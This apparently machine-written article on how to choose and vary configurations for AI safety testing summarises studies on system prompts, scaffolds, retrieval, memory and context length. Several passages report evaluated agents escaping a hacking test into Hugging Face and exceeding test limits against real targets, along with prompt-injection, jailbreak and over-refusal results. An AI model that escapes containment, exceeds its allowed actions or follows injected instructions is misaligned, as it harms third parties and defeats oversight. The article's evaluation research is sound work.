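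OpenAI's system card for Astra reports tests in several setups. The main tests of harmful content run without system-level safeguards, so the model has to meet the company's standard on its own. The jailbreak tests also leave out the production safeguards, and OpenAI says these tests measure only one layer of protection. The tests for users under 18 run with the age-specific protections on. For conversations about self-harm and violence, OpenAI also tested the model with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

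Testing with the safeguards off gives a reasonable upper bound on the rate of harmful content. A filter that blocks bad replies should not create more of them, so a low rate without the filter implies a low rate with it, if everything else stays the same. But this bounds only the effect of the safeguards, and an operator's system prompt or an added tool could still raise the rate above what OpenAI measured.

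### What the rules and company frameworks require

Developers who follow the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have to test more than a worst case. The chapter gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary, since developers can show compliance by other means, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the underlying rules. The chapter's lead drafters said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under it.

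The chapter applies to models rather than the products built on them, but its principle of contextual assessment extends risk assessment to the system architecture, other software the model may be integrated into, and the computing power available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. Its definition of "model" covers versions with different tools, fine-tuning and protections. The versions relevant to risk assessment include the most advanced, those same versions with few or no protections, and those in wide use.

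Appendix 3 sets the standard for elicitation. At a minimum, the developer has to do two things:

- match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model
- match the expected use context, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools.

The expected use context includes integrations planned for the model, as well as those already in use with similar models if the developer knows of them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. A developer that tested only a version without refusals in its own research scaffold might meet the first requirement and miss the second. But the Code sets no minimum number of configurations and no procedure for choosing them. It also covers only systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control, so it would rarely apply to a shop's improper refunds.

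The developer must also report its assumptions about how others will use and integrate the model, and compare the model's risks with protections in place to its risks when fully elicited. It must update the report if new tools, more computing power or new integrations materially change the assessment, so a conclusion about *W* can become outdated even if the model itself hasn't changed.

The Code uses a form of the bounding argument to compare one model with another. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed assessment if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk), and no known difference can be likely to materially increase the risk. The same conditions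 would be sensible for letting *W* stand for another configuration. The second requires running some tests in that other configuration, so the developer would have to check the ordering instead of assuming it.

Company frameworks have also favoured strong elicitation of dangerous capabilities. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required testers to assume that attackers could jailbreak or steal the model, and therefore to test versions without safety training. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework called for testing a version that almost never refuses, run at its highest settings with the best available scaffolds. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework put more weight on expected use, calling for scaffolding so that evaluations would cover the systems people were likely to build with the model.

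### Costs of the policy

If a developer applies the verdict on *W* to every product, some products will have restrictions they don't need. The shop's assistant can look up orders and issue refunds, but it can't run code or reach other companies' networks. Giving it the same strict hacking filters as an agent that can do both would do little for safety, and might block a customer's question about why the shop's website rejected a password.

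Trials in *W* also reveal little about ordinary deployments. The developer can't use them to forecast incidents or to tell an operator that its system prompt is causing trouble. The developer may also miss ways in which a new version behaves worse than the last. If an update made the model more likely to refund unverified customers, a hacking test without safeguards would probably not detect it.

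Testing a worst-case configuration can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models without the guardrails of its public products when agents broke out of the evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Help Net Security reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach and that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had come from one of its internal evaluations. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluations afterwards.

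AISI had its own incident the same month. It reviewed 122 runs of a hacking test and found 19 cases, across 10 runs, of an agent going beyond what the test allowed. According to AISI, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the actions targeted real people and organisations. AISI had switched off the classifiers and given the agents live internet access. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, it said these conditions do not reflect how the public accesses the models. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising under those conditions. AISI accepted that its own test design had played some part, but said it had not anticipated how severe the behaviour would be.

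OpenAI explains that the internet access let the agents download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. AISI's later test on the simulated company network ran with the internet off, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Turning it off makes an escape less likely, but it also takes away something a real attacker would have. Tighter containment of *W* therefore makes it harder to claim that *W* is the worst configuration anyone could reach.

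## Listing the factors and their levels

A developer can only choose from the configurations listed, and the list depends on how someone divided the possibilities into factors and levels. If the table omits a factor that matters, or puts two very different system prompts in the same level, careful selection from the grid's 43,200 configurations won't correct the mistake.

### Making the list

The developer can build the table in five steps:

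1. Write down everything an operator can set, and everything that changes without anyone setting it.
2. Group values that should lead to similar behaviour, and treat each group as one level.
3. Choose a few points on each continuous factor, such as context length.
4. Write down the combinations that cannot exist.
5. Record what the list leaves out, and why.

The inventory can start with the developer's API documentation, but that mostly covers settings rather than what the model receives as input. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to short written scenarios don't necessarily predict what an agent built on it will do. They compare models and agents by their inputs, outputs, interactions with the environment and internal processing, and these four categories can also serve as a checklist for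 the inventory. For the shop's refund assistant, the inputs include policy passages and notes about the customer. The outputs include payments as well as text. The interactions include error messages from the payment software, which a developer working only from API settings would probably miss. Internal processing includes the number of times the scaffold calls the model before the assistant answers.

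For a continuous factor, the developer should include the smallest and largest values that operators use, and usually make each level a fixed multiple of the previous one. Context lengths of 2,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 250,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) cover a wide range with four levels. If a pilot test shows the failure rate changing quickly between two adjacent levels, the developer can add another level between them.

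Some combinations on the grid cannot exist. A tool loop needs at least one tool, and a single call can't make use of tools because nothing returns their results to the model. These two rules exclude five pairings of a tool set with a scaffold. Each pairing has 2,160 configurations, so excluding them removes 10,800 and leaves 32,400. Programs that generate test lists can take such rules as input. The developer should exclude only impossible combinations and keep those that merely look odd. A tutoring company, for example, might give its assistant a payment tool to sell lessons.

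The developer should record the reason for each omission, because different reasons call for different follow-up. If it left out image inputs because few operators use them, it should reconsider when usage grows. If it had no suitable test cases for them, it does not know how they affect safety.

### Turning system prompts into levels

A system prompt is free text, so the developer has to describe prompts by properties that it can sort into levels.

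| Property | Possible levels | In the shop's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The six types in the grid | Customer service |
| Length | Under 500 words, 500 to 5,000, over 5,000 | About 800 words |
| Permissions granted | Answer only, act after confirmation, act alone | Pay small refunds without asking |
| Strictness | No rules on refusing, general caution, explicit rules with a default | Refuse if the customer's identity is unverified |
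| Conflict with the user | Little, frequent | No refunds after 30 days, which customers often request |

Using every combination would give 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 324 levels rather than six and expand the grid to about 2.3 million configurations. The developer can instead vary the properties in a smaller test first and keep only those that change the failure rate.

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collects 407 real system prompts from 62 vendors and sorts them into six types, including chat assistants, coding agents and narrow assistants built into other products. Coding agents' prompts averaged 3,878 words and narrow assistants' averaged 1,368. In five of the six types the standard deviation was larger than the mean, so a deployment's purpose is a poor guide to the length of its prompt.

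An automatic classifier assigned about 58% of the words in the collected prompts to tools and protocols and only about 5% to safety policy. It was right on 35 of 48 passages in a pilot check, so these shares are rough. Even so, a tester whose system prompt is just two sentences of safety rules is testing an unusual configuration. The published prompts for five Claude models averaged 3,080 words, while the leaked versions averaged 20,215 and consisted mostly of tool instructions. Most of the collection is leaked or reconstructed text that Patsakis and colleagues could not verify. They didn't run any models, and they leave open whether the differences between prompts change behaviour.

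Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how models behaved when only the system prompt changed. Each prompt set one of eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each priority at three levels of clarity, from a vague instruction to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases, and worded each level in three ways. This gave 72 prompts, which they ran on 13 models.

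A prompt can make a model refuse more harmful requests in two ways. The model may get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Signal detection theory separates the two effects with

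*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means that the model distinguishes better, and a lower *c* means that it refuses more readily.

All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts (average *c* of 0.302) than under the answering prompts (0.553). For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, close to the averages in the study, that difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. The prompts had much smaller and less consistent effects on *d*′. A strict prompt therefore tends to increase refusals of both unsafe and safe requests, and a developer that tested only unsafe requests would see only the improvement. The evidence is stronger for the ten open-weight models, which were tested on 850 requests under each prompt, than for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were tested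 on 28 to 30.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Its tests scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long text. A system prompt telling the models to consider the harmful implications made all three safer, but its effect on refusals of legitimate requests varied.

### Checking a group of prompts

Putting several prompts in one level assumes that the model behaves similarly under all of them. To check this, the developer can pick a few prompts from the level, run the same test cases with each, and compare the failure rates. They will differ somewhat by chance. If each of *k* prompts gets *n* trials and prompt *j* has *x*ⱼ failures, with a mean of *x̄*, the developer can calculate

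*X*² = Σ(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)² / [*x̄*(1 − *x̄*/*n*)].

When all the prompts have the same failure rate, *X*² averages about *k* − 1.

Suppose six customer-service prompts get 300 trials each and produce 4, 5, 6, 7, 5 and 21 failures. *X*² is 26.7, and it would exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time if all six prompts had the same failure rate. Without the last prompt, *X*² drops to 1.0, so the other five can stay in one level. The developer should then read the sixth prompt to find what sets it apart. If only that prompt includes an instruction to keep customers happy at any cost, adding the instruction to the other five would show whether it should be its own level.

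This check will often miss smaller differences. If one prompt had a failure rate of 4% and the other five had 2%, 300 trials of each would usually not reveal the difference. When failures are rare, the trials may produce none to compare, and the developer has to use harder test cases on which the model fails more often. Prompts with similar failure rates on hard cases may still differ on ordinary ones.

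The developer should also make the comparison separately for each type of request, because an average across types can hide those where refusals are unstable. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which complied with only about 4–5% of harmful requests overall. Small changes to the requests overturned more than 20% of refusals for some kinds of text, such as ransom notes, but none for executable malware.

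### Context length

A longer context can make a model refuse more or less, depending on the model. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful and harmless agent tasks. With random padding placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, or to half its starting level according to the results section. GPT-5's rate was very high without padding and did not fall with it.

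The change wasn't always gradual or in one direction. Grok's ability to complete tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000. A developer that tested only the shortest and longest contexts could miss the worst length. These models are at least a year old, so the particular lengths may not apply to newer ones.

A level of context length also has to specify what the padding contains and where it sits relative to the task. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction than when it was random tokens, and both it and Grok performed better with padding before the task than after it. At 200,000 tokens Grok refused less often, but its score fell to zero even on the harmless tasks, so the lower refusal rate does not mean that it did more harm. The developer therefore needs to record what the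 agent completed as well as whether it refused.

Another way to measure length is in conversation turns. In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid malicious content in material that a personal assistant agent reads during ordinary work, and counted how often the agent carried out the intended harm. On eight financial cases, the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 50% of the time in 10-turn conversations, 75% at 40 turns and 77.5% at 64. Against GPT-5.1, the rates were 75%, 92.5% and 95%. Eight cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that a fourth level beyond 40 turns would have added little to this test.

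### Tools and scaffolds

In the full benchmark of 120 cases, Wei and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in three scaffolds. Attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. NemoClaw adds restrictions on network and file access to OpenClaw, but attacks succeeded no less often overall. The most dangerous channel was email in Nanobot, while in OpenClaw it was the files that tell the agent how to do its work. With at most 120 cases per scaffold, chance could account for much of these differences.

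The differences are much larger in Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first without a scaffold and then inside each of five scientific agents. One test used an adaptive attack, which rewrites each request based on the model's earlier answers. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 54% against STELLA, an agent for biomedical research. Across the five agents, the rate ranged from 38% to 60%.

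Some agents were less safe than the model alone, even when nobody disguised the request. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave at least one harmful answer in three tries to 2% of the requests, compared with 20% inside ChemToolAgent and 72% inside DrugAgent. But the CACTUS scaffold lowered the adaptive attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%.

To look for the cause, Lee and colleagues switched off parts of two agents and repeated the adaptive attack.

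| Configuration | Attack success, GPT-5.5 | Attack success, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 2% |
| STELLA, complete | 54% | 30% |
| STELLA, external tools off | 52% | 28% |
| STELLA, memory off | 56% | 34% |
| Biomni, complete | 56% | 28% |
| Biomni, tools off | 60% | 22% |

With tools or memory switched off, the attack still succeeded far more often than it did against the model alone. With 50 requests per configuration, 54% and 52% differ by a single request, and the researchers ran each search only once.

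Lee and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that tools and memory had no effect. The parts of an agent depend on each other, so removing one can disrupt the rest. STELLA, for example, kept its code interpreter when its external tools were off, because it needs the interpreter to produce its final answer. Lee and colleagues call the results exploratory and say the results don't identify which components are responsible.

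At least two explanations fit the table. The agents' instructions or repeated calls to the model may cause most of the rise. Or tools and memory may each be enough to cause it, so the rate would fall only with both switched off. Lee and colleagues do not report that configuration. For the list, it is safer to treat each complete scaffold, in the version that operators run, as a level. A part can be added as a separate factor if the developer can switch it off without breaking the others.

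### Retrieval

Retrieval can make a model less safe even when the documents are harmless. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), An and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time with safe documents. More documents tended to make the models more vulnerable.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on what the documents contain. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions in four conditions: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Gemma-3-12B answered 25.7% of the questions correctly without documents, 74.9% with the answer available, 8.7% with related documents and 2.0% with random ones.

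The automatic safety judges produced similar results. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer and the fewest with random documents. Related documents raised the unsafe rate above the no-document level for Qwen and slightly for Phi, but not for the other three models. This only partly supports the earlier finding about safe documents, and the effect may vary by model.

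A level called "retrieval on" is therefore too broad. A developer that tested it with random documents would conclude that retrieval makes the model safer, when the model may only have failed to find the answer. The grid's levels (the operator's documents and the open web) are also too broad, because they describe where a document comes from and not what is in it. For the shop, a useful extra level would be a retrieved passage containing another customer's address.

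### Memory

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) changed a short memory about the user and kept everything else the same. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each question came with ten fixed search results, one of which made a false or conspiratorial claim. Each model answered each question ten times under each of ten memory conditions, including one with no memory, for a total of 3,000 trials.

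When the memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false articles in 54% of its answers, up from 24% with no memory. Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 26% to 20%, which could easily be chance, and the three OpenAI models never cited the articles. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect on average, so a developer who used only that memory to represent "memory on" would have missed the problem in Opus.

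Citing an article isn't the same as endorsing it, and these results provide little evidence about whether memory would lead the shop's assistant to pay improper refunds. But they do show that the content of a memory can matter more than its presence. Hagar also distinguishes a memory's content from which memories the system retrieves, how it turns them into text and how that text reaches the model. A developer could treat any of these as a factor. Hagar writes out one complete baseline configuration and defines every other condition by what it changes, and this method is useful for the whole list of factors.

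### Common mistakes

A developer can miss a factor's effect by testing levels that are too close together. Suppose the failure rate is 2% with 2,000 tokens of context, 3% with 10,000 and 8% with 250,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2,000 and 250,000 tokens at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 200 trials at each length. To detect the difference between 2,000 and 10,000, it needs about 3,800 at each. With only 200 at each, it would probably see no clear difference and might wrongly drop context length from the list.

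A test also can't separate two factors that always change together. In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) gave agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 a poor, a structured or a hardened context. Critical failures averaged 4.11 per evaluation with the poor context, 1.33 with the structured one and 1.56 with the hardened one. The structured context introduced a clearer role, better tool descriptions and more supporting documents at once, so the drop could have come from any of them. Bousetouane also reports that scores for particular features of the context correlate with the matching behaviour. For example, higher scores for supporting documents went with fewer invented facts. But the scores rose together from the poor context to the structured one, so each would tend to correlate with any behaviour that improved. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, and the study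 used the ProofAgent evaluation software to score the contexts and the agents.

Leaving a factor off the list is the hardest mistake to notice. In eight ClawSafety cases, Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 pieces of planted confidential data when its workspace identified colleagues by name. When Wei and colleagues replaced the names with job titles, it leaked 19. Few developers would think to list how a workspace refers to staff. In the context-length experiments, Hadeliya and colleagues reached GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's service and the other models through an intermediary. They acknowledge that safety filters added by a provider may have affected the results.

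Saving the complete text sent to the model in every trial makes such differences easier to find. Hagar's software saves this text and stops the agent from loading instruction files that happen to be on the researcher's computer. It can also run the trials in random order, so that if a provider changes its model partway through, the change is less likely to affect one level more than another.

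## Finding out whether configuration effects add or interact

The developer could test each factor alone and add up the effects. If tools raise the failure rate by one percentage point and long context raises it by two, the developer would predict a three-point rise for a configuration with both, without testing it. This method works only if tools raise the rate by the same amount in long contexts as in short ones.

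### Main effects and interactions

Suppose the developer tests the shop's assistant in four configurations and measures how often it gives one customer's details to another.

| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Tools off | 1% | 3% |
| Tools on | 2% | 6% |

Tools raise the failure rate by 1 point in short contexts and by 3 points in long ones. The main effect of tools is the average of these, 2 points. The interaction is the difference between them, also 2 points. Write *p*₁₀ for the rate with tools and a short context, *p*₀₁ for the rate with a long context and no tools, and so on. Then

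main effect of tools = ½[(*p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) + (*p*₁₀ − *p*₀₀)]

interaction = (*p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) − (*p*₁₀ − *p*₀₀).

Starting from context length gives the same interaction, since long context adds 2 points without tools and 4 with them.

These definitions come from agricultural research in the 1930s, according to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026). The statistician Yates halved the interaction as well, which would make it 1 point here. Published interaction figures can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same data.

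When factors interact, a factor's main effect may not match its effect in any real configuration. Tools add 2 points on average, but they don't add 2 points for any operator in the table.

### Rates and log-odds

If the two effects added, the rate with both would be 1 + 1 + 2 = 4%. The observed rate is 6%, which is 50% higher, so the effects clearly interact.

Many analyses use the log-odds scale instead. The odds of a failure are *p*/(1 − *p*), and effects that add on the log-odds scale multiply the odds. Tools multiply the odds by 2.02 and long context by 3.06. If the baseline odds are 0.0101, the predicted odds with both are 0.0101 × 2.02 × 3.06 ≈ 0.0625, or a failure rate of about 5.9%. The 6% failure rate with both is close to that prediction, so there is almost no interaction on this scale.

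The developer should use rates when it cares about the number of incidents. If it is deciding whether operators may combine tools with long context, a rate of 6% instead of 4% means 200 more leaks in every 10,000 requests, whether or not the effects interact on the log-odds scale. Log-odds are usually better for predicting a combination that nobody has tested, because the predictions stay between 0 and 100%. With a baseline of 60% and single-factor rates of 80% and 90%, adding the increases in rate predicts an impossible 110%, while adding the increases in log-odds predicts 96%.

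*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. The study scored 1,272 conversations with 14 models. Some users held beliefs that matched the medical evidence, and others promoted unproven therapies or doubted proven ones. Users asked their questions either in one continuous conversation or as separate prompts.

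| | Separate prompts | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs match the evidence | 8.2% unsafe | 2.2% unsafe |
| Beliefs contradict the evidence | 21.2% unsafe | 8.1% unsafe |

Kouzy and colleagues tested for an interaction on the log-odds scale and found no significant one (*P* = 0.57). In percentage points, a belief that contradicted the evidence added 13 points with separate prompts and 6 in one conversation. That 7-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors if every conversation is independent, which would make it just significant. Conversations with the same model are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The direction of the difference also depends on the scale, since the belief multiplied the odds by 3.0 with separate prompts and by 4.0 in one conversation.

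Changing the scale cannot remove an interaction in which an effect reverses direction. Kouzy and colleagues worded each question positively ("effective", "safe") or negatively ("ineffective", "dangerous"). For alternative therapies, positive wording produced unsafe responses in 15.4% of conversations and negative wording in 1.6%. For proven treatments, positive wording produced fewer unsafe responses than negative wording (8.7% versus 13.4%), although that difference fell just short of significance (*P* = 0.06). A tester who varied the wording only for proven treatments might have concluded that positive wording was safer.

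### Why factors interact

One factor can have an effect only when another is present. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a document on the shop's server. With retrieval off, the assistant never reads the document and leaks details in 0.1% of trials, with or without the hidden instructions. With retrieval on and no hidden instructions, the rate is still 0.1%. With retrieval on and the instructions in place, it is 20%. Adding the separate effects predicts 0.1% on either scale, which is 1/200 of the actual rate.

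A safeguard can mask a fault. If long context raises the rate of bad replies from 1% to 5%, and a classifier catches 98% of them, customers see the rate rise from 0.02% to 0.1%. A tester with the classifier on would measure a rise of 0.08 percentage points instead of 4, so the two factors interact on the percentage-point scale. There is almost no interaction on the log-odds scale, because long context raises the rate about fivefold with or without the classifier. But if the classifier catches only 80% of bad replies in long contexts, the visible rate rises to 1%, fifty times the short-context rate, and the factors interact on both scales.

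An interaction can also appear because a rate is already so close to 0% or 100% that it can't move much further. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested whether agents would delete files when a memory record falsely claimed the authority to order it. One experiment crossed two system prompts (one permissive, one prohibiting deletion) with two kinds of attack text (a single fixed wording and a set of new wordings). Five models each got 200 trials per combination.

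With the fixed attack, the stricter prompt lowered o4-mini's deletion rate from 96% to 40.5%. With the new attacks, the rate was 0% under both prompts. The prompt's effect therefore seems to depend on the attack, but because the rate with the new attacks was already zero, the experiment cannot show whether the stricter prompt would have helped against stronger new attacks. Leong saw an interaction for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro but could not identify one for the other three models because their rates were at the floor. The user's request changed along with the system prompt, so the experiment also cannot separate their effects.

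A tester who gets a rate of zero should check that the behaviour was possible. In a related test, Leong also asked the agents to make deletions the user had authorised. In one arrangement of the messages, Gemini 3 Flash Preview made none of 50. Its 0% deletion rate under attack in that arrangement is therefore not evidence that it resists attacks.

### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras's scaffold experiment is the largest test of these questions for safety. Gringras ran every model on every benchmark in every setup, so the results can show whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model or the benchmark. The four benchmarks measure social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

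In the ReAct scaffold, the model can reason, call a tool and read the result up to five times. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the original may revise it once. The map-reduce scaffold splits up the question, and a final call combines the answers.

Gringras decided beforehand to treat a scaffold as equivalent to a direct call if the 90% confidence interval for its effect lay within 2 points of zero. ReAct and the critic scaffold both met this criterion, with an average loss of 0.8 points each. The critic scaffold's interval ran from −1.4 to −0.3.

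That result applies only to the average. With the critic scaffold, GPT-5.2 lost 11.9 points on the bias benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.2 gained 9.7 on the misconceptions benchmark. When Gringras checked each scaffold on each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons met the same standard. Averaging over models and benchmarks cancels effects with opposite signs, so testing more questions makes the average more precise but doesn't show how a scaffold affects any one model.

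One reason for the losses may be that a critic told to look for bias pushes the model to say it can't tell the answer when it can. Some bias questions come with a passage that doesn't give enough information to answer them, and the model should say so. In others, the passage states the answer plainly. The critic scaffold raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 96.8% to 98.6% but lowered it on the answerable ones from 84.9% to 67.9%.

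The effects of map-reduce cancel in the same way, but on a larger scale. The figures below are percentage-point changes from a direct call, and a positive number means a safer score.

| Model | All benchmarks | Sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | excluded |
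| Llama 4 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| All models | −7.3 | +0.4 |

Gringras excluded Gemini's sycophancy results because a different version of the model had answered. For the other five models, the average change is only 0.4 points, even though Opus and Llama each moved by more than 16 points, in opposite directions. A developer that read only the bottom row would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy.

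Part of the contrast may come from the models' different baselines. When called directly, Llama gave a non-sycophantic answer only 11% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus, so Llama had more room to improve and could lose at most 11 points.

Gringras also checked whether the parts of each split-up question repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. They did for half of Opus's questions and a quarter of Llama's. Llama gave non-sycophantic answers 35.8% of the time when the parts left these details out and 12.4% when they included them. For Opus, the figures were 46.0% and 18.7%. Llama may have gained because its parts usually left these details out. But this analysis was exploratory, and the questions on which a model repeated the details may have differed in other ways.

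### Missing answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce dropped the answer options from most parts of a question, which could explain some of its loss.

To see how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every call and ran 200 bias and misconception questions on five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama. The estimates are rough, and GPT-5.2's could be anywhere from 4% to 67%. Adding the options also changed the instructions in each call, so the remaining loss could have several causes. The test did not include sycophancy, so it can't explain the contrast between Opus and Llama on sycophancy.

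A question's format can change a score even when no scaffold splits the question. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 on misconceptions and 19.6 on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect differences in scoring as well as in the answers.

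Format interacts with the model too. On sycophancy, Opus scored 42.1% with multiple choice and 75.0% with open-ended questions, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and 60.0%, so which model looks less sycophantic depends on the format. A developer whose operators use the model in open conversation would be wrong to use the multiple-choice scores to choose between the two.

Instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. Gringras also compared versions of a scaffold that made the same four calls but gave different review instructions. With mild instructions, accuracy on the bias questions stayed within 4 points of a direct call for every model. A forceful instruction to check for bias lowered accuracy on those questions by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. A forceful instruction to check for misconceptions raised accuracy on the misconceptions benchmark for all six models.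 Gringras reports these results as descriptive and did not run the planned statistical tests on them.

There are other reasons for caution about the exact figures. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus from the results reduces the average map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6. The scaffolds were also simpler than most commercial ones, and the models called a tool in only about a quarter of ReAct runs.

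### A small share of the variance

Scaffold choice explained 0.5% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. A factor that affects a yes-or-no outcome normally explains a small share of the variance, so the 0.5% figure doesn't show that scaffolds hardly matter.

The average safety rates were 75.9% for direct calls, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. The variance between these four rates is about 0.00086. At an overall rate of 73.7%, the variance of individual answers is 0.737 × 0.263 ≈ 0.194. The first variance is about 0.4% of the second, close to the published share, even though map-reduce causes about one extra unsafe answer in every 14 compared with direct calls.

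A factor explains an even smaller share of the variance when failures are rare. One that doubled the failure rate from 1% to 2% would explain less than 0.2%. A developer shouldn't drop a factor from its list because this share is small.

The share for scaffold also leaves out its interactions. Its interaction with benchmark explained 1.5%, about three times as much as scaffold alone. The largest accuracy gap between best and worst setups was 47.5 points, for DeepSeek on misconceptions.

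### Evidence from other experiments

Leong found effects that reverse between models in a separate test of agents that delete files. The test compared two arrangements of the messages, one ending with a tool's output and the other with the user's message. The arrangements also differed in other details. Switching to the one that ended with the user's message lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unauthorised deletion from 28.8% to 5.2% but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.2% to 54.8%. Leong chose these models because their earlier results had differed, so reversals may be less common among models in general.

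Combinations of ordinary instructions can also do more damage than their separate effects suggest. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measured how often models wrote correct programs, which is a measure of reliability and not of safety. They combined three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency, for 27 prompts, and ran each on 164 problems with five OpenAI models. They then compared every combination of all three with the sum of the separate effects:

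interaction = actual rate − (baseline + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect).

The largest shortfall, 12.2 points, occurred when GPT-4o-mini had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, while acting as an expert under moderate urgency. The GPT-4.1 models were resistant to this kind of loss, and structured formats improved the results of o3-mini, a reasoning model.

The 12.2 points cannot all be attributed to the three factors acting together, because the formula subtracts only their separate effects. The remainder also includes any interaction between format and persona, format and urgency, or persona and urgency. The figure is also likely to be exaggerated because it is the largest of 40 estimates (eight combinations on each of five models).

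*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found much less evidence of interaction. The study split each of 190 harmful requests into the task, such as "write a script", and its harmful purpose, such as exploiting a security flaw. Each part appeared in English, Chinese or Spanish. Translating the harmful purpose into Chinese lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate by 8.3 percentage points on average, while translating the task had no detectable effect.

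Zhou and colleagues tested eight interactions for refusal in their two main models, and only one was significant after correction for multiple tests. In that case, putting both parts in Spanish lowered DeepSeek's refusals by 4.7 points less than the separate effects predicted. The 95% interval runs from 2.1 to 7.9 points, so the study could easily have missed other interactions of a few points. GPT-5.4-mini, which they added later, refused at least 97.4% of requests in every combination, so it had little room to show any effect.

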